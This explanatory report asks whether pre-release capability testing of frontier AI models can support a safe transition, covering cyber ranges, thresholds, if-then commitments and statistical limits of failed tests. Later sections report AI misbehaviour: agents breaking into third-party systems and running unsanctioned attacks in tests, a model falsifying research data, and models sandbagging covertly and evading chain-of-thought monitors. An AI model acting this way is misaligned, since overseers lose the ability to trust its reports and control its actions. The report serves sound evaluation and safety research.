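# Can testing AI capabilities before release support a safe transition to advanced AI?

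## What are capability evaluations, and what is a safe transition?

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do when testers push it to do its best. Companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before releasing a new one, often with help from government institutes and outside specialists. Testers look mainly for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human direction. If a test reveals such an ability early, the developer and everyone else have some time to prepare. Several companies are trying to build AI that can do most intellectual work, and many people who worry about the transition to such AI now hope that the tests can help make it safe, as well as individual products.

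### Why developers have to test for abilities

Programmers write the features of most software, so they know which features it has. A large language model gets its abilities through training instead. Its core is a neural network containing billions of numbers, called parameters. Training gradually adjusts these numbers, first to make the network better at predicting huge quantities of text, and then to make it score higher on tasks such as writing code that runs. Engineers choose the data, the tasks and the amount of computing power, but they don't write in specific abilities, such as planning a break-in. Nobody can yet produce a full list of a model's abilities by examining its parameters.

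During training, engineers can measure how well the network predicts technical text. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from an industry body of AI developers called the Frontier Model Forum, describes this measure as a useful early signal, but engineers cannot use it to work out which particular tasks the finished model will be able to complete. Expert forecasts have not been reliable either. Late in 2024, researchers published FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2 per cent, and the mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems to remain too hard for AI for at least several years. A few months later, OpenAI's model o3 solved 25.2 per cent, according to *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of AI testing methods.

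A model that can break into a network won't necessarily do so unasked, so testers separate capability evaluations from propensity evaluations, which measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. OpenAI built a propensity test after an incident in which AI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into a third party's systems. Its researchers took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added nearby security infrastructure as bait, which a model could attack instead of solving the task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56 per cent of the tests, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

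In the same month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software the victim relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. This is compatible with the apparent progress described above, since a model can show a tendency in one situation and not in another. A propensity is therefore harder to establish than an ability, because a single episode can show that a model is able to do something but not how it usually behaves.

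### One evaluation from start to finish

In the spring of 2026, AISI tested the hacking ability of GPT-5.5, a model OpenAI was preparing to release. The case is a fairly complete example of how a test informs a decision.

Testers begin this kind of evaluation by working with security experts to write out how an attack might unfold, then ask how much of it a model could carry out. In this case, the threat was an intruder who already had access to part of a company's network and wanted to reach the valuable data inside. This takes people time and skill because they have to chain together dozens of steps across many machines.

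Testers then choose how closely to imitate the threat. The Frontier Model Forum's guide describes a quick method: compare the new model on standard question sets with an older one that the developer has already judged safe, and stop there if the new model does worse. Testers can also look for one skill that experts regard as the bottleneck, such as laboratory technique for a biological weapon. Simulating a long stretch of the attack itself takes more work but gives more direct evidence. AISI did this with The Last Ones, a cyber range, or mock network for practising attacks. The range has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to the theft of data from a protected database, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Its weak points are common ones, such as unpatched software and reused credentials.

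The next step is elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability. A model that refuses to hack, or runs out of time, will look less capable than it is. OpenAI therefore gave AISI a version of GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals, along with the version it planned to launch. Computing time matters too. In the usual set-up for this range, described in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a program lets the model alternate between reasoning and typing commands, supplies standard hacking tools, and allows up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Even that may be too little. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which covers a model from Anthropic, reports that performance was still improving when the budget ran out.

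GPT-5.5 completed the whole range, The Last Ones, in one of ten attempts, according to its system card, the safety document OpenAI published at launch. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4, had never completed it. Mythos Preview, the first model to do so, had succeeded in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between one success and three could easily be chance, and a later AISI post reports three successes for GPT-5.5. Scores can also go out of date quickly. According to the same post, a newer checkpoint (a later snapshot of the same model) of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and also completed a second range that the earlier checkpoint had failed to finish.

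AISI concluded only that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack a small, poorly defended company network on its own if someone had already given it access. The test range had no active defenders, so the result does not show how the model would perform against a well-run security team.

A developer needs a capability threshold to turn a result like this into a decision. The threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards are supposed to apply. OpenAI sets its thresholds in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the top level for hacking, called Critical, if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish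 when given only a general goal.

Neither success on a weakly defended range nor the nine failures could show whether either condition was met. OpenAI therefore ran further tests of its own, including one in which GPT-5.5 worked for days on widely used, well-protected software. It found credible flaws but never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI thought the model's main weakness was judging which leads deserved more effort. The company classed GPT-5.5 as High, the level below Critical, and released it with expanded safeguards, while inviting security professionals to apply for access with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's staff had no formula for turning scores into a classification, so they used their judgment to weigh several tests that supported somewhat different conclusions.

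OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold and that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model two days later with stronger resistance to misuse and automatic monitoring of the model's tool use.

### Who runs the tests

Developers do most of the testing, since they have the model first and know it best. They have a commercial interest in the results, which is one reason for bringing in outsiders. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI worked with two government bodies, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and with two independent groups: Irregular, a private security laboratory, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Outside testing can be brief. SecureBio's assessment ran from 2 to 9 April, on versions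 that differed slightly from the one OpenAI released to the public.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count institutes similar to AISI in ten other countries, including France and Japan. They consider it a weakness of the British approach that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and so depends on companies' goodwill.

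Outside testers do not always find what the developer finds. OpenAI based its Critical finding partly on expert-led tests in which Astra built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities its testers observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The findings may differ partly because "hardened" covers a wide range of defences. This ambiguity matters because the threshold depends on that word.

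### What AI could do by December 2026

By December 2026 the leading models worked as agents. Given a goal, they planned, used software tools and carried a task through many steps with little human help. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent at about 40 minutes a task, according to OpenAI. In biology, SecureBio had found months earlier that GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on its tests of specialist knowledge, although the results were less conclusive when the model had to carry out tasks. In hacking, models had gone from barely managing beginners' exercises to solving Zero Energy in under three years. AISI spent five months building this range, with stronger defences and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run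 took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported, because the models were doing original security research of a kind it had not seen before.

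### Transformative AI and a safe transition

Transformative AI means AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The change could come from many systems together, and the definition does not require a machine that thinks as people do or surpasses them at everything. A test score alone cannot show that transformative AI has arrived, because the effect on society depends on what the models can do, how widely people use them, and for what.

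A safe transition is one that reaches transformative AI without three kinds of disaster. The first is mass-casualty misuse, in which a person or group uses AI to kill on a large scale, for instance with an engineered disease. Most tests for dangerous knowledge are meant to detect this risk. The second is loss of human control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people can no longer stop or correct them. The third is a lasting seizure of power, in which a government, company or small faction uses AI to gain control over everyone else that nobody can later undo. In this case, the AI may work exactly as its owners want.

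The definition also requires that mistakes stay correctable. Nobody expects a change this large to happen without errors, so people need to be able to notice bad decisions and reverse them. For AI systems, this is partly an engineering problem. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led from Beijing and Cambridge, recommends that where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, people should keep the ability to take over from a system, roll it back to an earlier state or shut it down. The condition also applies to institutions, so voters need to be able to remove a government that has used AI badly, and courts need to be able to overrule a company.

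By this definition, a transition could be safe and still bring mass unemployment, widespread fraud and many serious accidents. Some writers would call a transition successful only if people also shared its benefits fairly. The narrower definition has a practical advantage because people who disagree about distribution can accept it. But safety and fair distribution are not fully separable. If a few owners collected nearly all the gains from AI, they might use their wealth to acquire the kind of lasting power that the narrower definition rules out.

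A release can also be safe while the transition is not, because a pre-release test covers one model, from one developer, behind one set of safeguards, and the dangers of the transition come from all the models together, including those that companies keep for their own use. OpenAI's protections on Astra work only as long as people have to go through OpenAI to use a model of that strength. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, expects hacking ability comparable to Astra's to become available during 2027 in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. He cites AISI's estimate that these models trail the best closed ones by four to six months.

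## How could testing before release make the transition safer?

Tests can make the transition safer only if people act on the results. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of how this could work in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The group included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

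In their scheme, developers first test weaker models to try to forecast what a planned model will be able to do, and use the forecast to decide whether to train it. They test again at intervals during training. When the model is ready, the results help them decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what protections. They keep monitoring it after release, because users find methods that testers missed. Test results also inform how closely a company guards the model's parameters and what it tells outsiders.

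### The argument

At full strength, the case for the tests has five premises:

1. AI models may acquire abilities that could lead to a catastrophe, and developers cannot reliably predict which abilities a new model will have.
2. Testers who push a model to do its best can find such an ability, or a lesser one that comes before it.
3. They can find it early enough for people to prepare before anyone uses the dangerous ability to do harm.
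4. Enough developers, governments and other people will act on the warning.
5. Their actions will reduce the chance of mass-casualty misuse, loss of human control or a lasting seizure of power.

Therefore, testing before release makes a safe transition more likely than it would be without the tests.

The conclusion is only that testing makes the transition safer than it would be without testing. To refute it, a critic would have to show that useful warnings are very rare, or that false comfort from good results does more harm than the warnings do good. An example of a dangerous ability that some test missed would not be enough, and Shevlane and colleagues themselves call testing necessary but not sufficient. Even sceptics accept part of the second premise. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests have limits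 no amount of effort can remove, but they agree that when a model completes a task, this is conclusive evidence that it can do so.

### Four ways a result can reduce risk

The most direct use of a test result is to halt a model's development or release. A developer can pause a training run, train a smaller model instead, or change the methods that produced a dangerous ability. It can also decide not to release a finished model, which matters because release greatly increases the number of people who could misuse it. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers to prepare for a halt by having other projects ready for the idle computers and by not promising customers or investors a release date. Many companies have at least included the possibility of halting in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links capability thresholds to safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that designs tests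 for dangerous abilities, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine include conditions for halting a release and eight include conditions for halting development.

Usually a developer would rather release the model with better protection. An early warning is then mainly useful because it gives staff time to build safeguards against dangerous uses and theft of the model's parameters. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) writes that company leaders can easily come to see safety and security teams as separate from the real business of making better models. Once a threshold ties the next model to particular safeguards, a missing safeguard could delay that model, so leaders hire people to work on it sooner. Painter, METR's policy director, reports having seen this happen.

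Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop these policies and later joined Anthropic, gives an example from the company in his February 2026 essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. To block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic had to build filters into its products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and make sure partners selling access to its models ran the same filters. Karnofsky believes the company would not have achieved such strong protection without something like its policy, though he is unsure whether the goal deserved so much effort.

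One company's safeguards do little good if a rival releases a similar model without them. Supporters of testing therefore hope that results will help companies and governments agree on what to do. Barnett and Thiergart think that results can give people a shared reference point when they argue about regulation or the pace of development. Anthropic (2026) describes a plan to install safeguards itself when one of its models reached a threshold, then use its evidence to urge others to do the same. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, eleven companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first in September 2023. But Anthropic concedes that its thresholds mostly failed to produce agreement about the danger.

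A developer can give society notice without waiting for agreement, by warning other developers about a training method that went wrong, publishing its risk assessment for criticism, or showing legislators what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart add that tests can give early warning of which jobs AI is likely to automate and where power is becoming concentrated. Notice also helps people prepare for models that the tested company does not control. Open-weight models are only months behind, so a finding about GPT-6 Astra is also a forecast of what they will soon be able to do, and the people who maintain hospital networks can plan around it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they deploy a new frontier model.

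Publishing results can backfire, however. A model that scores high on dangerous abilities is often strong in general, so a rival may learn from the results that it has fallen behind and cut its safety work to catch up. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers tell each other only when a model has passed certain high thresholds, and withhold the details until release.

### If-then commitments

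People who want to use tests in these ways still disagree about when dangerous abilities will arrive. Someone who expects them within two years wants safeguards now, while someone who expects them in thirty years, or never, sees only the burden. If-then commitments are meant to be acceptable to both. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs more time to install them.

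His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The would-be attacker in it has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The commitment applies to a model whose advice could give this person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer may release such a model only in a form that would reliably keep a determined attacker from getting this advice. The developer must also store the model's parameters where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not release or keep the model.

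METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explained why if-then commitments might appeal both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it is too early to worry. If the tests are accurate, development stops only where dangerous abilities appear. Suppose, for illustration, that the safeguards cost $100 million and the tests cost $5 million. A rule that required the safeguards immediately would cost $100 million whatever happened. Under an if-then commitment, a sceptic who sees a 2 per cent chance of the ability appearing expects to pay $7 million. Someone who thinks the chance is 60 per cent expects to pay $65 million, but would have to buy the safeguards only if the ability appeared.

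Requiring safeguards only once tests find a dangerous ability works less well when the safeguards take a long time to build. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky suggests a buffer, so that safeguards are required when tests show that the ability is near, before it has clearly arrived. He also expects companies to forecast when they will need each safeguard and to hire accordingly. Both measures mean spending money before anyone knows whether the danger is real. Sceptics therefore have to accept higher costs, and people who disagree about how soon dangerous abilities will arrive will also disagree about how large the buffer should be.

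Competition creates another difficulty, since a cautious company might stop while a reckless one carried on. Under an escape clause METR proposed for this case, a company that has exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation, may continue if it believes its rivals' progress poses an unacceptable risk. It must then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own development is no longer safe. METR said from the beginning that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. It saw them partly as practice, in which companies could develop methods and train people for regulators to draw on later. Karnofsky likewise wrote in 2026 that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal.

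### Looking for an earlier sign

Testers look for precursor capabilities, which are lesser abilities they expect to appear before a dangerous one. If they waited for the dangerous ability itself, nobody would have time to prepare. One approach is to give the model an easier version of the task they fear. For instance, a model that answers biology questions badly is unlikely to be a good adviser to someone building a biological weapon.

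Another approach is to break the dangerous ability into parts. Pistillo and Stix, in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), look for components that a model must have before it can have the full ability. Their example is scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A system must be able to reason that other people can affect it before it can reason about the need to undermine their oversight. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) recommends that researchers compile a full list of such components and use them as the last warning thresholds before the dangerous ability.

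A necessary precursor can't appear later than the dangerous ability that depends on it, but the two could appear together. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a third factor, such as a new training method, might produce both at once. They also describe a case in which the precursor appears first, but the dangerous ability follows before the next scheduled test. The case for testing therefore needs evidence about how much time separates the two, as well as which comes first.

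*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) provides some of this evidence for small language models. Across 80 training runs, the ability appeared at about 1.19 times the training step at which its precursor appeared, so a precursor at step 10,000 would predict the ability at around step 11,900. In four sets of trials, the ability appeared within the predicted range in 39 of 40 cases. The best version of the signal raised no false alarms in 33 runs designed to provoke them, although a simpler version failed in all ten runs of one type. This is encouraging, but the method requires researchers to already understand the mechanism inside the network that precedes the ability, and the study did not establish that it works for frontier models.

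### How much warning is enough?

Even a reliable precursor is useful only if it appears early enough. A simple calculation shows what "early enough" means. It needs a measure of ability that can double, such as the length of task a model can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would take. Suppose that ability doubles every *d* months and that danger lies at *r* times the warning level. After *t* months, ability has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). Setting this equal to *r* and solving for *t* gives the lead time, the period between the warning level and the danger:

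lead time = *d* × log₂(*r*)

The lead time must be longer than the sum of the gap between tests, the time a test takes, and the time needed to install safeguards. The whole gap counts because a model could pass the warning level just after a test.

Suppose models become dangerous at four times the warning level, or two doublings above it. Developers test every three months, each test takes one month, and safeguards take six months to prepare, so they need ten months of lead time. If ability doubles every seven months, they have 14 months and the safeguards are ready in time. If it doubles every four months, they have only eight months and the safeguards arrive too late. The figures in the table, including the doubling times, are illustrative.

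| Case | Lead time (months) | Time needed (months) | Enough warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability doubles every 7 months | 14 | 10 | Yes, by 4 |
| Ability doubles every 4 months | 8 | 10 | No, short by 2 |
| Every 4 months, with monthly tests | 8 | 8 | No margin |
| Every 4 months, with safeguards half built in advance | 8 | 7 | Yes, by 1 |
| Every 4 months, with the warning level halved | 12 | 10 | Yes, by 2 |
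| Every 7 months, but testers draw out only half the ability | 7 | 10 | No, short by 3 |

In this example, testing more often still doesn't allow enough time in the faster case, because installing safeguards takes most of the ten months. Building them ahead of time helps more, which is a reason to value the early hiring that Painter describes. Halving the warning level also works, since it adds a doubling to the warning period, but it makes false alarms more likely. METR worried in 2023 that tests might not be able to catch the early signs without constantly sounding the alarm. The last row shows how weak elicitation uses up the warning period. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) uses a formal model to make a related point, that if testing has been limited and new models appear safe, a cautious government should suspect that testers are underestimating the risk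 and will notice a threshold late.

Google DeepMind's policy uses part of this reasoning. The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, aimed for a test after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a combined measure of computing power, data and better algorithms) and after every three months of further training. The company planned to set a warning level that a model would reach while still more than one such interval away from the dangerous level. This buffer covers the gap between tests but not the time needed to install safeguards. If a model reached the warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company said it would pause development or release, or run more precise tests. A pause would delay only the company's own models. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the buffer and allows for more frequent tests or a different warning level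 if progress speeds up.

Other companies have left longer gaps. METR's December 2025 comparison quotes Microsoft's policy of assessing its frontier models at least every six months. In the example above, a six-month gap would raise the time needed to 13 months, leaving one month to spare even at the slower rate of progress. The test itself may also take longer than a month. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial on biological risk and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

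For society as a whole, the delay before open-weight models catch up can add to the lead time. If the developer's safeguards hold and nobody steals the parameters, the most dangerous users have to wait until they can download a comparable model. A five-month delay would extend the lead time in the faster case from eight months to 13. But patching a whole country's computers or stockpiling vaccines could easily take longer than the six months allowed here for a company's safeguards.

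### What the argument takes for granted

The calculation assumes steady growth. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a breakthrough could take a model past the warning and dangerous levels at once, and that better algorithms could do this without more computing power. If ability jumped fourfold between two tests, the lead time in the example would be zero, whatever the usual doubling time.

Adequate safeguards must also exist. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, says it is hard to know what protections will suit abilities far beyond those of current models. In some cases people know roughly what they need but cannot yet build it. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". In such a case, a warning from testing could still justify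 stopping, but developers could not release the model with adequate protection.

Somebody also has to accept the drawbacks of acting on test results. Anthropic no longer promises to do alone everything it thinks safety requires. Since February 2026, its policy has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the version that took effect in July still does (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

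The argument also assumes the harm comes after the test. That is reasonable for misuse by customers, who cannot use a model before they have access to it. The assumption is less reasonable for loss of control, because Barnett and Thiergart think a misaligned model, one whose aims conflict with its developers' aims, could cause a catastrophe during training or while its developers were using it.

Finally, developers treat the absence of a warning as permission to proceed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability thresholds that let a developer go ahead if the model is below the threshold, or if it is above the threshold and has adequate safeguards. In the first case, the decision is only as sound as the evidence that the model is below the threshold. Shevlane and colleagues warned that too much faith in test results could lead companies to release dangerous models, and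 Karnofsky thought in 2024 that it would probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous ability completely.

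## Can a test show that a model lacks a dangerous capability?

Testers learn more when a model passes a test than when it fails one. A model that breaks into a practice network can break into at least that kind of network. A model that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have had poor tools, too little time or a badly worded task, or it may have refused or held back. In Barnett and Thiergart's terms, tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities (the least it can do) but not an upper bound (the most it can do). Developers rely on an upper bound whenever they release a model on the grounds that it is below a capability threshold.

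### Lower and upper bounds

Even a lower bound needs careful reading, because a model can complete a task without using the ability the test is meant to measure. ExploitBench asks models to turn known flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra got full marks, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), some of these flaws may have been in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. The successful attack shows that Astra has some hacking ability, but the score is a poor guide to how it would do against unfamiliar flaws. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor.

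A test score is also a less reliable guide to what a model can do in the real world than it seems. If a model answers 60 per cent of a standard set of hacking questions correctly, testers can expect a similar score on more questions from that set, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that real attackers don't take their tasks from the set. A model may do much better in the real world, where people can try approaches that the testers never considered.

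Upper bounds on a model's capabilities are harder to establish than lower bounds because testers have no principled way to tell when they have drawn out everything the model can do. Each failure depends on a particular prompt, set of tools and time limit, and somebody may later improve any of these. Models can also pick up skills from material they read during a task, which researchers call in-context learning. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might learn the missing skills as it works, and testers can't easily predict whether it will.

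How much a missed capability matters depends on the danger. To assess misuse, testers only need to find what attackers could get the model to do. They can gain an advantage over attackers by using a version that doesn't refuse requests, or by training the model further on dangerous tasks, while customers get only a monitored product. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work in principle, though it would be harder against states than against amateurs. The advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's parameters or somebody steals them. To assess loss of control, testers would need to get close to the model's true limit rather than just outdo human attackers, because a misaligned system acting on its own might use abilities that no tester had drawn out.

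Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators make developers state and defend what they assume when they treat a failed test as reassuring. For an existing model, they list three assumptions:

1. The developer has considered every route by which the model could cause serious harm.
2. A model that fails the substitute task in the test would also fail the real one.
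3. The testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

Forecasts about future models require seven assumptions. Versions of the same three must hold for the next model and for the precursor capabilities that testers look for. The precursors must also be necessary for the dangerous capability and appear early enough to give adequate lead time. The developer must track everything that increases ability, including better data and algorithms, and forecast accurately from this information.

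Under the proposal, outside experts would review the developer's reasons for its assumptions. Development would stop if tests revealed an unacceptable danger or if the developer couldn't justify those assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify several of them, especially for systems acting on their own, so the rule would probably halt development of high-risk systems until the science improves. People who find that too strict can still use the list of assumptions to check a safety case built on a model's inability to do harm, since a low score could mislead if any of them is false.

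### What 300 failures leave open

Suppose that testers have solved all these problems and only have to worry about chance. They set a model the same kind of task 300 times, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians usually set this probability to 5 per cent:

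(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. The solution is therefore close to *p* = 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. For 300 trials, the rule gives an upper limit on *p* of 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

Even a 1 per cent success rate would produce 10,000 successes over a million attempts, and people could make far more than 300 attempts once a model is on the market. The true number could also be zero, and the test result would be compatible with either. Testers would need about three million failures in a row to bring the limit down to one success in a million. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest cyber range cost $168. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000 and three million would cost about $504 million. Testers who can afford only ten runs, as on The Last Ones, learn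 much less, because ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26 per cent.

A small test can easily miss a rare behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task 10,000 times, and OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data in 17 of the runs. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 300 runs would have had a 60 per cent chance of seeing no falsification. Apollo also did 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing. By the rule of three, the true rate in that setting could still be as high as 150 in a million. Apollo was measuring a propensity, but the arithmetic is the same for a capability.

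The formula also assumes that trials are independent and drawn at random from the situations that matter. Real tests don't meet either condition. If all 300 runs use the same inadequate tool, they may all fail for the same reason, and the later runs add very little information. Attackers look for weak targets instead of picking tasks at random. They change their approach when something fails and can share a method that works, so one success may lead to thousands more. A test can also overestimate the success rate, as AISI's ranges may have done by leaving out human defenders. The 1 per cent limit therefore applies only to one test set-up, and the real success rate could be well above it.

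### How much can better testing raise a score?

One of the largest recorded gaps between a model's test score and its actual capability comes from 2024. CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, included buffer overflows, a common type of memory error that attackers can exploit. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of them. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model a new scaffold, the program that supplies a model's tools and instructions. Barnett and Thiergart report that the model then exploited 71 per cent on its first attempt and 100 per cent when allowed several. Repeating the original test would have given a more precise estimate of the model's score under the original setup, without showing that it could do much better with a new scaffold.

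Today's models come with better tools, but testers still run into similar problems. In November 2026, Anthropic gave teams of specialists access to Claude Mythos 5.2 to see how much it could help with difficult biological work. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the company's finding that the teams had significant trouble with the products and tools around the model, not necessarily caused by the model itself. If the tools caused the trouble, the results may understate what people could do with the same model and better software.

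Too little computing time has a similar effect, as when Mythos Preview ran out of budget on AISI's range while still improving. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published a curve showing how performance changes with the amount of reasoning the model does, instead of a single score. The curve is more informative because if it is still rising at the highest setting, that suggests testers haven't found the limit.

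Refusals can also hide an ability. OpenAI gave Astra four tests of the practical laboratory knowledge that a novice would need to make a biological weapon. Because the model refused to answer some questions, the company also calculated a cautious score that counted every refusal as correct.

| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
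| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

On the test of tacit knowledge (the kind people usually acquire by doing the work), Astra scores above the warning level if refused questions are counted as correct, and below it otherwise. The first, more cautious score is probably too high, because Astra would have got some of the refused questions wrong. The cautious scores were above the warning level on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated the model as High in biology. OpenAI thinks two of those three tests may be saturated.

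An outsider who tests the public product may also get answers from a different model. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, when customers ask Anthropic's Fable 5 about hacking or biology, the product may pass the request to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8, and notify them. If Opus 4.8 then fails the task, the tester learns that the safeguard is working, but not what Fable 5 could do without it.

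Further training can uncover abilities too. Taylor, Black and colleagues (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025) trained some models to hide an ability and found that training on a single worked example from the test restored their full performance. Some models that had not been trained to hide anything also improved. Either ordinary testing had underestimated those models as well, or the example had taught them something new.

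More effort in testing does not always reveal more ability. OpenAI also tested whether Astra could help experts design new biological threats, using a version of the model that doesn't refuse such requests. This version scored 0.35 on a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, compared with 0.40 for the ordinary model. On a test about how coronaviruses enter cells, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.42. Both versions were well below OpenAI's warning levels of 0.60 and 0.75. The gap between measured and full ability thus varies greatly between tasks, and testers have no standard correction to add to every score. Barnett and Thiergart think future models might be easier to test because they may depend less on special tools, though they consider this very uncertain.

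### When a model underperforms

Poor tools lower a model's score by accident. A model may also be sandbagging, which means doing worse on a test than it could. A model can sandbag without scheming. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a developer might try to remove dangerous knowledge but only hide it, or might deliberately train a model to fail safety tests. They also worry that future models could underperform strategically.

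Researchers from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic held a contest to find out whether testers would notice when a model performed below its ability. One team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three did not underperform, but the team could give any of the five harmless oddities, such as switching between languages, to confuse the testers.

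The testers had 160 person-hours to find which of five models were sandbagging by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models. They then had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 worked examples. With these, they classified two of the five correctly, still worse than chance.

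A contest with one team of testers can't establish how often sandbagging would go unnoticed in general. The opposing team had also trained its models to fool the testers, which imitates a dishonest developer well but perhaps not a model that learned to sandbag by accident. If a model decided to underperform without being trained to, the decision might be visible in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

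Results for GPT-6 Astra make it harder to rely on the chain of thought. OpenAI told Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to underperform on 400 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. The models answered each question three times, and both lowered their accuracy from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, another AI system that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. The first layer of the monitoring OpenAI uses in practice, which can also see a model's actions, caught almost none of either model's deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

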